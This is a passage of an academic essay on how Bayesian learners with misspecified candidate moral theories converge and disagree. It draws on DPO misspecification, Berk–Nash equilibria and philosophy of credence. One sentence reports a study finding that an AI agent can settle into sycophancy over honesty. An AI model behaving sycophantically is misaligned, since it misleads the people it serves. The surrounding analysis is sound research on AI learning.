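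Maximising expected choiceworthiness leaves the posterior alone and brings in the stakes when the learner acts, but this helps less as the learner sees more cases. Suppose that in a grave case one option is better by 1,000 units according to S, which is correct here, and worse by one unit according to G. The learner will choose that option until its odds on G exceed 1,000 to one. After 50 cases, the average log odds are 3.5 nats, or about 34 to one, and the learner still gets the grave cases right. After 100 cases they are 7 nats, or about 1,100 to one, and it starts getting them wrong. After 1,000 cases the odds are around 3 × 10^30 to one, and no realistic stake could outweigh them.

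The alternative is to multiply the log-likelihood of each answer by what is at stake in the case when updating. This can reverse the order of the candidates because it raises the likelihoods in each case to a different power, whereas tempering raises them all to the same power and leaves the order unchanged. G's weighted divergence is 17.6 and S's is 0.088, so the learner now prefers S.

The drawback is that a weight of 1,000 makes the learner treat one answer as a thousand independent answers that all agree. A single answer in a grave case then multiplies the odds by 9^1000, even though the teacher gets one such answer in ten wrong. If 1% of the cases have a weight of 1,000 and the others a weight of one, 100 answers are worth only about 1.2 equally weighted ones by the standard formula for effective sample size.

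Asking more questions about grave cases would be safer than weighting them more heavily. If grave cases made up 91% of the evidence instead of 1%, the candidates would rank in the same order as they do with the weights, and each answer would be a real observation, so errors could average out across them. But grave cases are rare, so most of the questions would have to be hypothetical, and the teacher's judgments about imaginary disasters may be less reliable than those about ordinary life.

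A deeper objection is that moral theories disagree about the stakes, so U and R can each come out closer than the other under the weights its own supporters might choose. Under mix 1, System A ranks U above R if TRANSFER cases count more than 1.5 times as much as the others. A utilitarian might well count them three times as much, because relieving severe need produces so much welfare. U's weighted divergence would then be 1.055 and R's 2.109. A defender of rights might instead count HARM cases five times as much as the others, believing that injuring someone is the worst thing at stake. The divergences would then be 3.164 for U and 0.703 for R.

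Averaging the theories' stakes according to the learner's credences doesn't remove the circularity. If U gained an early lead by chance, TRANSFER cases would count for more, and their answers mostly favour U, so the lead would tend to grow. Averaging also requires a common scale for the theories' stakes, which may not exist. If someone outside the learner fixes the weights instead, that person has already settled part of the moral question.

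The learner could also ask the teacher how much each case matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that language models need this kind of information. Developers usually train these models on ordinal judgments, which record which of two responses a person prefers but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably use such judgments alone to identify the model people would most prefer. If one model corrects a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt, the rankings within each prompt don't show which improvement is worth more. They therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better response, and found that adding these to the training data improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

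Willingness to pay is harder to use for moral stakes. It depends on how rich people are, and a teacher who cares too little about distant strangers will also put too low a price on helping them. The stakes would then contain the same errors the learner was supposed to correct for.

### The same dependence in language-model training

Two papers on how language models learn from human preferences show the effect of the mix of cases in much larger families. Both study reward functions, which assign a number to each possible response to a prompt. Reward functions are not moral theories, and neither paper tests whether a system learns ethics. Both methods select the best-fitting candidate instead of computing a posterior, although with enough data the posterior concentrates on that same candidate. The mathematics of learning with a family that lacks the truth still applies to moral learning.

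Both papers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns rewards into a likelihood. The probability that a person prefers response a to response b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance.

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward function to people's choices and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two steps. It treats the model's own probabilities as a reward function, so a response has a high reward if training has made the model more likely to produce it. A model with a limited number of adjustable parameters can represent only some reward functions this way, and those are DPO's candidate family.

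Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO selects the reward function in this family with the smallest total KL divergence from people's true preferences, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it. The result depends on these weights unless the true reward function is in the family, in which case DPO finds it whatever the weights are.

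Their example has one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The model starts out equally likely to give each response and has a single adjustable parameter. Moving it in one direction raises the reward the model assigns to the middle response and lowers the reward it assigns to the best response by the same amount, while the worst response stays at zero. Moving it in the other direction does the reverse, so no setting ranks the three responses correctly.

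Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst. People prefer the middle one 73% of the time, and the model can match this by giving it a reward of 1. But that setting also gives the best response a reward of −1, which implies that people prefer the middle response to the best one 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. Training has made the best response less likely than it was at the start and lowered the average true reward. If most of the comparisons are instead between the best response and the middle one, the parameter moves in the opposite direction, and the model ranks the best response first but the worst above the middle one.

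With these rewards, if people compare the best response equally often with each of the other two, the reversal happens once comparisons between the middle and worst responses are more than about 3.65 times as common as either of the other two comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and perfect optimisation, so neither a shortage of data nor faulty training can explain the failure.

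Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable reward. The extra variables enlarge the family until it can represent the true rewards, and a constraint keeps them from changing which language model would be best. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. On biology questions, DPO lowered its score from 55.9% to 52.4%. We would expect these results if misspecification was holding DPO back, but the extra variables might help for other reasons.

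Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) test more directly where learning ends up in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons finds the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to people's real preferences, again with each pair weighted by how often it comes up. They then checked this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 16 items, used a small neural network to score how well each item suited each of the others, and generated comparisons from the scores.

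For the misspecified version, Pukdee and colleagues added cycles to the preferences, so that *a* became somewhat more likely to beat *b*, *b* to beat *c*, and *c* to beat *a*. No set of scores can represent a cycle, because *a* would have to score higher than itself. They balanced the cycles so that the closest set of scores stayed the same, and they didn't change how often each pair came up. A learner should therefore arrive at the same scores from both datasets but predict people's choices less well in the one with cycles.

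| Comparisons | Error in scores, no cycles | Error in scores, cycles | Error in predicted choices, no cycles | Error in predicted choices, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The figures are averages over five runs. The error in the scores is the typical distance from the closest set of scores, and the error in predicted choices is in percentage points. The learner got closer to the same scores with or without cycles, as the theorem implies. Its predictions stayed much worse with cycles, and the gap grew slightly with more data, from about 3.3 points at the smallest sample to 3.9 at the largest. Both prediction errors were still falling at the largest sample, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where the error with cycles would level off.

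Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward functions on real preference data, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the functions on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. The function trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time, and the one trained on SHP was right 78.4% of the time. The two trained on safety-focused datasets were right 74.8% and 74.0% of the time.

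To explain the differences, they measured what they call connectivity. This is the lowest ratio, across all pairs of reward functions in the family, of disagreement on the training data to disagreement on the test data. A low value means that some candidates disagree much less on the training data than on the test data, as U and E would if a learner trained without BURDEN cases and then had to decide some. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity. But SHP had the highest and still did worse than UltraFeedback, and there were only four datasets, which differ in many other ways, so the evidence that connectivity explains the results is suggestive at best.

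### Learners that choose their own cases

In all these examples, something other than the learner determines the mix of cases. But a learner that acts on its beliefs often influences which cases it sees next, and then which theory is closest depends on what the learner already believes.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the standard account of where such a learner can come to rest. They combine Berk's theorem with the idea of an equilibrium from game theory. A way of behaving is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

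- The behaviour is the best available, given the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the candidates closest to the truth, where the divergence weights each action by how often the behaviour includes it.

The second condition doesn't restrict what the learner believes about actions it never takes, beyond what its candidates already imply. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions, as long as the learner may choose at random between actions. They also prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it settles down.

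In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales follow a straight line, starting between 33 and 40 at a price of zero and falling by 3 to 3.5 for each unit of price. The line through the true averages starts at 42 and falls by 4, so it is not among the candidates.

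If the monopolist always charged 2, the closest line would start at 40 and fall by 3 for each unit of price. That line implies sales of 10 units at a price of 10, which would earn 100, so the monopolist would want to switch. If it always charged 10, every line that fits would imply that the low price earns far more, so it would want to switch back. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The closest line then makes both prices seem to earn 66.7. The monopolist goes on believing forever that it sells 6.7 units at the high price, although it regularly charges that price and sells an average of 2.

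Another example is nearer to a moral mistake. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are unrelated, but she believes the second will equal the first plus the effect of her comment. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the students she criticises will improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, and those she praises will get worse by the same amount. The closest candidate is therefore that criticism helps and praise harms. Acting on this belief, she ends up criticising some above-average performances.

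*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same concept to an AI agent that chooses between honesty and sycophancy. It finds that, depending on the agent's mistaken model, honesty, sycophancy or both can be equilibria, or the agent may alternate between the two. Making honesty more rewarding than sycophancy is therefore not enough to make such an agent honest.

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens over time when a learner has two false candidates and two actions. The learner uses a common method called Thompson sampling. Each time, it picks a candidate at random, with probability equal to its credence in that candidate, and acts as if that candidate were true. When the candidates recommend different actions, three patterns are possible, apart from borderline cases. Which one occurs depends on which candidate is closer to the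 truth under each action.

In the self-confirming pattern, each candidate theory recommends the action whose results favour it. Suppose the candidates are R and E, and the learner asks about a HARM case when it picks R and a TRANSFER case when it picks E. R is right about HARM and E is right about TRANSFER, so the learner gets more evidence for whichever theory is ahead. It becomes certain of one of them, and which one depends partly on early luck. An adviser could end up in this position if a reputation for defending rights brought it mostly questions about injury.

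In this example, the learner's chance of becoming certain of R equals its initial credence in R. The next answer favours R with probability 0.9 if the learner has picked R and 0.1 if it has picked E, which is what a learner with those credences would expect, so its credence in R stays the same on average. Since the credence can only end up close to 0 or 1, a learner that starts at 70% must end close to 1 in 70% of runs. Once the learner has settled, the teacher contradicts it only 10% of the time, which is the noise rate the learner assumed.

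One candidate uniformly dominates another if it is closer to the truth whichever action the learner takes. Its credence then goes to 1 from any starting point. E would uniformly dominate U if each action brought in some BURDEN cases.

In the self-defeating pattern, each candidate recommends the action whose results count against it, as with the earlier learner that asks about TRANSFER when it favours R and about HARM when it favours E. Dai and colleagues prove that the learner's credences then never settle, but the share of time they spend at each level becomes stable. With R and E and a 10% noise rate, the learner spends about 40% of its time exactly undecided, 49% with a credence of 0.9 in one theory or the other, and 11% with a credence of about 0.99 or more. Each gain for one theory leads the learner to collect evidence against it, which pulls the odds back towards even, whereas in an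 ordinary tie the odds wander ever further from even.

Dai and colleagues show how a single mistaken assumption can produce this. A firm is unsure whether demand is high or low, and both of its candidates underestimate how strongly customers react to price. If it believes demand is high, it charges a high price, sells less than either candidate predicted and concludes that demand is low. It then lowers the price, sells more than either predicted and concludes that demand is high. The cycle occurs only if true demand lies in an intermediate range. If the firm overestimates how strongly customers react, it settles on one candidate instead.

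With more than two candidates, a learner may rule some out and keep moving among the rest. Dai and colleagues argue that, under a mild symmetry assumption, the conditions for a learner never to rule out any candidate become harder to meet as the number of candidates grows. A learner with a long list should therefore usually settle on one candidate or keep alternating among a few.

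## Why systems with different candidate theories can disagree for good

Under mix 1, System A becomes certain of the rights-based theory R and System B becomes certain of the egalitarian theory E. Both receive the same answers from the same teacher, follow Bayes' rule, and assume the correct noise rate. Yet R and E give opposite verdicts on every HARM and TRANSFER case, which together make up 70% of the evidence.

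The argument that more evidence will not bring the two systems together has four premises:

1. The systems have different candidate families.
2. Neither family contains the true theory.
3. Each system's posterior concentrates on the theory in its own family that is closest to the truth.
4. Those two theories give different verdicts on some cases.

The systems therefore keep disagreeing about those cases, with increasing confidence, no matter how many answers they share.

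In the running example, the evidence increases the disagreement between the systems. Suppose each starts with equal credence in its two candidates. System A then starts at 50% probability that the teacher will answer "permissible" in any given case, because U and R always disagree. System B starts at 90% for HARM and TRANSFER, where U and E agree, and at 50% for BURDEN. After a few hundred answers, System A is at 10% for all three case types, while System B is at 90% for HARM and TRANSFER and 10% for BURDEN. They still agree about BURDEN, but the gap on HARM and TRANSFER has doubled from 40 points to 80.

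Under mix 2, System A settles on U instead. U and E differ only over BURDEN, so the two systems disagree on just 10% of cases.

### How much the argument needs

Two families can overlap and still lead to different conclusions. Systems A and B both list U, but neither settles on it under mix 1. They would be sure to agree if the closest of all the theories on the two lists were on both.

Two systems that list the same theories can also disagree for good if they differ on how likely each theory makes the data. For example, suppose two learners both list U and E. One assumes 10% noise for both theories, and the other assumes 10% for U but only 1% for E. Under mix 1, they will disagree about every BURDEN case because the second learner settles on U. Different priors alone would not have this effect.

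The argument holds even if only one of the systems lacks the true theory. A third system that had the true theory among its candidates would become certain of it and still disagree with System A about every TRANSFER case. Theorems on the merging of opinions, such as the one in Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, don't apply to this pair because they assume that each learner gives the truth some credence.

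The disagreement is sure to be permanent only if the mix of cases is stable, because a change in the mix can move a posterior from one theory to another. After 1,000 cases of mix 1, System A's log odds for R over U average 352 nats, but under mix 2 they fall by about 1.05 nats per case. About 330 cases of mix 2 would bring System A back to even odds, and further cases would move it towards U.

The premise about verdicts can also fail. Two theories may count the same acts as wrong for different reasons, and then the systems disagree only about why an act is wrong. That disagreement could still matter later, if the systems faced a case where one theory's reason applied and the other's did not.

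Systems A and B can't settle their disagreement by telling each other what they believe. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot have different posteriors for a claim if those posteriors are common knowledge, which means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Liang gives the proof, which relies on the common prior. But Systems A and B have different priors, since System A gives E no credence. Neither has private information about the teacher to share, so when System B announces that it is certain of E, System A learns only that System B started with a different list of candidate theories.

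System A could also treat System B as a second teacher with the same 10% noise. Suppose System B has already settled on E. In 100 typical cases of mix 1, it answers "permissible" 70 times and "not permissible" 30 times, which favours U over R by a factor of 9^40. The real teacher's answers favour R by only 9^16, so System A ends up certain of U. Its disagreement with System B falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but its error rate rises from 40% to 60%, even though System B makes fewer mistakes than System A did. System A has also counted the teacher's answers twice, because System B's verdicts came from the same answers.

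### A limit on the disagreement

Suppose one theory gives the wrong verdict in a fraction *a* of cases and another in a fraction *b*. Whenever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree in at most *a* + *b* of the cases.

When the only possible verdicts are "permissible" and "not permissible", two theories that are both wrong about a case agree about it. So if the theories get fractions *a* and *b* of cases wrong, and *c* is the fraction that both get wrong, they disagree on exactly *a* + *b* − 2*c* of cases.

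| | System A's theory and errors (*a*) | System B's theory and errors (*b*) | Errors in common (*c*) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 | R, 40% | E, 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Mix 2 | U, 20% | E, 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under mix 1 the disagreement equals the bound, because R is wrong only about TRANSFER and E is wrong only about HARM. Under mix 2 the disagreement is well below the bound of 30%, partly because both theories wrongly permit HARM.

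The bound gives a reason to want richer families. Suppose all the candidates have the same assumed noise rate and each family contains some theory with an error rate of 5% or less. The closest theory in a family is then the one with the fewest errors, so each system settles on a theory that is wrong in at most 5% of cases. The two systems therefore disagree on at most 10% of cases, even if their families have no theory in common.

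However, a richer family of candidate theories lowers the limit on disagreement, but not necessarily the actual disagreement. If both systems had listed only U, they would have agreed about everything and been wrong 60% of the time. Adding R to one system's list and E to the other's cuts their error rates to 40% and 30%, respectively, but creates all of their disagreement.

The error rates *a* and *b* also depend on the mix of cases. If no type of case is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the evidence, each theory's error rate can grow by at most a factor of *k*, so the bound on disagreement becomes *k*(*a* + *b*). Two theories that are each wrong 1% of the time could disagree on up to 20% of cases if the cases they get wrong became ten times as common.

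There is no bound on how much the systems can disagree about types of case that never appeared in the evidence. Suppose the teacher answers only questions about BURDEN. System A settles on R and System B on E. Both theories are right about every BURDEN case, so the systems agree completely, and the teacher contradicts each system in 10% of cases, the rate each system expects. When HARM and TRANSFER cases first appear, the systems disagree about every one.

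### The same hypotheses with different likelihoods

In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, the economists Bohren and Hauser (2021) work out when learners with different mistaken models can end up certain of different things, an outcome they call entrenched disagreement. In their main model, people want to know which of two states of the world is real. They act one after another, and each person gets a private signal about the state and sees what everyone before them chose. People come in several types, which can differ in their preferences and in their assumptions about how signals arise and how other people interpret them.

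Suppose one type is certain of the first state, another is certain of the second, and their choices produce a pattern of actions. The disagreement is stable if, for each type, the pattern is closer in KL divergence to what that type expects under the state it believes in than under the other state. If the reverse is true for even one type, the disagreement almost surely does not last.

The types start from the same prior, so there must also be some way for them to reach this position. Bohren and Hauser give a sufficient condition for two types, which concerns the two actions that are the strongest evidence for each state. When both types are nearly certain of the same state, one type must interpret these two actions as more favourable to the alternative state than the other type does. Some run of actions will then push their beliefs apart. If this condition and the stability condition both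 hold, there is a positive probability that the types become certain of different states, whatever prior they share. This can happen even though Bohren and Hauser assume that the types agree about which signals and actions are stronger evidence for which state, and differ only over how strong that evidence is.

One of their applications has three types of people who try to make the correct choice:

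- **Level 1** follows only its own signals.
- **Level 2** believes that everyone else is level 1, so it treats each earlier choice as independent evidence and tends to imitate the majority.
- **Level 3** believes that nearly everyone else is level 2, so it tends to go against the majority to correct for the imitation.

Level-2 and level-3 people almost surely never agree in the long run. If most people are level 2's assumed type, level 1, then level-2 people's assumptions are nearly right and they learn the truth, while level-3 people become certain of the false state despite their more sophisticated reasoning. If most people are level 2, either type may be the one that learns the truth. If most are level 3, beliefs cycle forever.

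The comparison of divergences applies to moral learning too. Bohren and Hauser note that their set-up becomes a special case of Berk's when the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and the answers Systems A and B receive don't depend on the systems' beliefs. Each system reaches its own closest theory from any prior that gives both its candidates some credence, so the two don't need a lucky run of answers to end up disagreeing.

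They prove that if everyone's model is close enough to correct, everyone almost surely learns the true state. This is their most reassuring theorem, but it does not apply to systems A and B. In their setting, all types consider the same two states, one of which is real, and are wrong only about the likelihoods. A and B have exactly the right noise rate but still cannot learn the truth, because the true theory is not among either system's candidates.

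The two learners who both list U and E are a closer moral equivalent. They disagree because one assumes 10% noise for E and the other 1%. A small difference in assumed noise would not make them disagree, as one would expect from Bohren and Hauser's theorem. The second learner settles on U only if it assumes less than about 1.8% noise for E. If it assumes between that and 10%, both learners settle on E.

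Such learners might end their disagreement by discussing what each theory predicts. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, model a group whose members exchange both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning the probabilities they think each hypothesis gives to the evidence. In every round, each member takes the geometric average of its neighbours' interpretations and of their beliefs, then updates on a new observation. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that the interpretations converge to a single one, which lies closest to those of the most influential members. If one hypothesis is strictly closer than the others to the group's combined data under that interpretation, everyone becomes certain of it.

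In one version of the main example, two communities are judging whether a vaccine works. 70% of people have received it, and vaccinated people make up 40% of severe cases, so it is preventing about 71% of severe disease. The first community expects vaccinated people to make up 30% of severe cases if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't. The second expects 5% and 80%, because it assumes a working vaccine gives near-perfect protection. If each community learned on its own, the first would correctly conclude that the vaccine works, while the second would conclude from the same data that it doesn't, because 40% is so far from 5%.

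If the communities exchange interpretations, they come to agree, but their conclusion depends on whose interpretation spreads. If the first community has 90% of the influence over interpretations, both learn the truth. If the second has 90%, both reject it. Members of this model can't use the evidence to correct a bad interpretation because they revise their interpretations only by talking to each other. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides describe this as the model's main limitation. Real people who kept seeing data that contradicted their expectations might well revise their interpretations.

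The same averaging would make the two learners with different noise rates agree. With equal influence, both would arrive at 3.2% noise for E and settle on E. If the learner that assumes 1% had 90% of the influence, both would arrive at 1.3% and settle on U, which is wrong twice as often as E under mix 1. Exchanging interpretations is not enough to make Systems A and B agree, because System A has never considered E and so has no interpretation of it to average with System B's.

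### Pooling the candidates

Systems A and B could avoid this disagreement by exchanging theories as well. If each adds the other's candidates with positive credence, and both use the same noise rates, they have the same family of U, R and E. Both then settle on E under mix 1, where it has the smallest divergence of the three, and also under mix 2.

Combining the two systems' lists of candidate theories answers the argument for lasting disagreement and can also reduce errors. The closest candidate on the combined list is at least as close to the truth as the closest on either original list, because all the old candidates are still included. With a common noise rate, the theory that both systems settle on is wrong no more often than the better of the two they would have reached separately. In the example, System A's error rate under mix 1 falls from 40% to 30%, while System B's stays the same.

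But the true theory is still missing from the pooled list. Both systems are now certain of a theory that wrongly permits every HARM case, including those System A used to judge correctly. Pooling can even leave the systems with no guidance. If one of them also contributed the vague theory V, which gives no verdict on any case, both would become certain of V under mix 1.

Pooling also removes the disagreements that could alert a supervisor to mistakes. Before pooling, Systems A and B disagreed about every case that either got wrong, so a supervisor who checked all their disagreements would have caught every mistake, although this would have meant checking 70% of cases. After pooling, the systems never disagree, so the same supervisor would check nothing and miss the 30% of cases that both get wrong.

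### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Agreement between learners is evidence that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. One of Bohren and Hauser's examples shows how this condition can fail. Some people slant every signal towards one state, while others interpret their own signals correctly but don't realise that anyone is biased. If there are enough strongly biased people, both groups become certain of the same false state, because the unbiased people interpret everyone's choices as if nobody were biased.

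In moral learning, a whole set of theories can share a blind spot. A famous example is the "last man" case, which the philosopher Richard Routley presented in a 1973 paper arguing for a new, environmental ethic. As Lamb (2018) recounts in *The Last Man*, the last person to survive the collapse of the world system sets about killing every animal and plant he can, painlessly if you like. Routley thought this was clearly wrong. He used the case against a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably.

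Lamb explains why the usual objections to destroying nature don't apply. One can't object that people need the forests and animals, or will need them in future, because there will be no more people. We can even imagine that the destruction happens after the last man's death.

Suppose that U, R and E concern only human beings. U permits the act because it reduces nobody's welfare. R permits it because R protects people's bodies and property, and nobody else is left to have either. E permits it because E gives priority to the worst-off person, and the last man is the only person. So Systems A and B agree that he does nothing wrong, and pooling their candidates changes nothing. If Routley is right, all three theories are mistaken, and their errors cancel out in the formula for disagreement.

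Asking the teacher about the last man wouldn't change either system's posterior, because the answer would count equally for or against every candidate.

Some versions of these theories can condemn the last man, which is a good objection to using the example this way. A utilitarian who counts the welfare of animals can object that he deprives them of the pleasures they would have had, and a defender of rights can hold that animals have a right not to be killed. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth* says only that traditional theories struggle to articulate what is wrong with the act, which is more cautious than saying they permit it.

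These two replies don't cover everything Routley had in mind. Neither explains what would be wrong with destroying a forest that contained no animals. And if wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, a utilitarian who counts their welfare might have to approve of killing them painlessly.

Ideal utilitarianism, which holds that pleasure is not the only thing good in itself, can go further. Lamb points out that G. E. Moore, its best-known defender, had used a similar example in 1903. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no one could ever see, one very beautiful and the other just a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and rational to help bring it about. On that view, the last man may be destroying something good even if no creature ever misses it. Moore thought that unseen beauty had only a tiny value compared with people's appreciation of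 beauty, but the last man's destruction does little good that could outweigh even that. By 1912 Moore had come to think that nothing could be good in itself without some feeling or consciousness.

One could also deny that there is any mistake to explain. Lamb quotes the philosopher John Passmore, who treated human interests as paramount and refused to apologise when a colleague called him a "human chauvinist". On this view, what U, R and E agree on about the last man is correct. A bolder defence is that morality by definition concerns only human beings. Routley and Routley reply in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition can't settle the matter, because people already use words like "moral" and "value" without that restriction.

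The objection does show that the blind spot belongs to particular versions of the theories, not to welfare, rights or equality as such. So whoever draws up a system's list has to choose which versions to include, and everyday evidence won't correct a poor choice. Suppose a learner lists two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only human welfare and one that also gives some value to unseen nature, as Moore did in 1903. Both permit the act in HARM, BURDEN and TRANSFER cases, so the teacher's answers never change the odds between them. A learner that starts out evenly divided between the two stays evenly divided about whether the last man does wrong, whereas a learner that listed only the first version would be certain that he doesn't.

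## What a credence means when every candidate is false

Suppose System B accepts what MacAskill and colleagues say about the moral errors of past generations and concludes that U and E are both false. After 100 typical cases of mix 1, Bayes' rule still gives odds of about 8 × 10^22 to one in favour of E. If a credence in E is the probability that E is true, those odds make no sense, because System B should give both theories a probability of 0.

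Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem. If a learner's background knowledge implies that a theory is false, the probability axioms give the theory's negation a probability of 1 and the theory a probability of 0. The same is true of every other candidate. No evidence can raise a prior of 0, so the learner would have rejected all the candidates before hearing the first answer.

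Yet researchers often calculate probabilities for hypotheses they know to be false. One of Vassend's examples is the reconstruction of language family trees. Every candidate tree assumes that languages split instantly and then stay separate forever, which linguists know is false.

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, argues that adding a catch-all hypothesis would not help. A learner that knows its candidates are highly idealised would have to give the catch-all practically all the probability, leaving 0 or almost 0 for each of the others. He and Vassend both conclude that the number Bayes' rule assigns to an idealised candidate must mean something other than the probability that it is true.

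### The probability of being closest

Vassend objects to giving the probability instead to a claim such as "E is the best of the candidates", because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood and such a claim doesn't supply one. In BURDEN cases, E with 10% noise gives the answer "not permissible" a probability of 0.9. Since E and U differ only over BURDEN, the claim that E is closer to the truth than U implies only that the teacher gives this answer more than half the time, which could mean 51% or 99%.

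Vassend's own proposal keeps the probability attached to E but changes what it means. On his verisimilitude (closeness to the truth) reading, the learner's credence in E is the probability that, among the theories under consideration, E is the closest to the truth. E keeps its likelihood of 0.9. It can have a positive probability even when the learner knows it is false, because a false theory can still be the closest of those considered.

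This reading requires a measure of closeness, and Vassend thinks the right measure depends on what the learner wants. He considers predicting a storm's maximum windspeed from its minimum air pressure, using only straight lines, when we know that the true relationship is curved and that windspeed changes slowly with pressure. Someone designing a building to withstand storms needs the largest error to be small. By that standard, certain steep lines cannot be the closest, so they should have a prior of 0. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the true curve would count as perfect, and steep lines should have a higher prior because they are more likely to cross it.

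Under Bayes' rule, the posterior settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Near-certainty in a theory can therefore mean that the theory is probably the closest only if the learner's measure of closeness picks out the same candidate. In the earlier example about stakes, the learner becomes certain of G, although S is far closer to the truth as measured by the harm each theory's mistakes do.

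Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, defends KL divergence as a measure of distance from a probabilistic truth, but notes that it ignores how far apart the possible outcomes are. Suppose a teacher grades acts as "fine", "dubious" or "wrong", and always grades a certain act as "wrong". One candidate gives almost all its probability to "dubious" and another gives almost all to "fine", and both give "wrong" the same small probability. Their KL divergences are equal, even though the first candidate seems closer to the truth. Niiniluoto sketches an alternative that measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the three grades are evenly spaced, the second candidate is then about twice as far from the truth as the first.

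Even when KL divergence is the right measure, the posterior can overstate the probability that a theory is the closest. Suppose System B starts with equal credences and receives ten answers about BURDEN, six of them "not permissible" and four "permissible". The odds on E are 9^2, or 81 to one, which gives E a credence of 99%. But E is closer than U if the teacher answers "not permissible" more than half the time, and six answers out of ten are weak evidence for that. A learner that began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would give E only a 73% probability of being closer.

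With enough evidence both figures approach 100%, so the difference between them matters mainly when evidence is scarce or the candidates are almost equally close to the truth. Vassend doesn't insist that conditionalisation, the usual rule for updating, is right for his reading. He says the standard arguments for it depend on treating a hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is true, so a different rule may sometimes be rational.

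### Supposing that one of the candidates is true

According to Sprenger, the learner's credence in E is how confident it would be in E if it supposed that one of its candidates fully and correctly described the process behind the evidence.

Sprenger takes the idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested that people arguing about what will happen if H is true add H hypothetically to what they know and reason from there. Sprenger also lets the supposition override what they know. For example, someone who knows that a die is biased can still work out that a fair die would produce two sixes in two rolls with probability 1/36, and would get the same answer if no fair die existed.

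The suppositional reading fits System B's arithmetic. If either U or E were true, and the teacher erred in 10% of cases, then six answers favoring E and four favoring U would make E 81 times as likely as U. System B's 99% credence in E is therefore correct under that supposition, even though both theories are false.

A supposition of this kind fixes the likelihoods but not the priors. Vassend complains that Sprenger doesn't say how to evaluate these counterfactual probabilities. Sprenger welcomes the gap because he wants his account to allow different ways of choosing a prior, including Vassend's.

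Sprenger's account of supposition is harder to apply to moral theories than to dice. For Sprenger, supposing a hypothesis means considering only the possible worlds in which it governs the system under study. If moral truths are necessary, there is no possible world in which a false moral theory is true. But there are possible worlds in which the teacher's answers agree with E 90% of the time, and the calculation needs only those. System B's supposition is therefore easier to understand as a supposition about the pattern in the teacher's answers than about morality itself.

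### How far the two readings agree

Vassend argues that each reading can be translated into the other. He interprets Sprenger's supposition using David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which evaluates "if A were the case, B would be the case" by checking whether B holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which A holds. If we have a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, we can rank each theory by the most similar world in which it is true. Conversely, if we have a ranking of theories by closeness to the truth, we can rank each world by the closest theory that is true there. Once the rankings match, E is the candidate closest to the truth exactly when E is true in the most similar world in which some candidate is true, so the two claims have the same probability.

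Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks this idea is basically correct but its technical details need elaboration and correction. He recommends the tools in his book *Truthlikeness* for combining closeness with Bayesian probabilities.

R and E tie for closest to the truth when HARM and TRANSFER cases are equally common. A learner that knew this would give each a probability of 1 of being closest, because both are. Vassend's axioms permit this, since they require the candidates' probabilities to add up only if at most one candidate can be the closest. Bayes' rule doesn't, and the posterior swings between the two theories instead.

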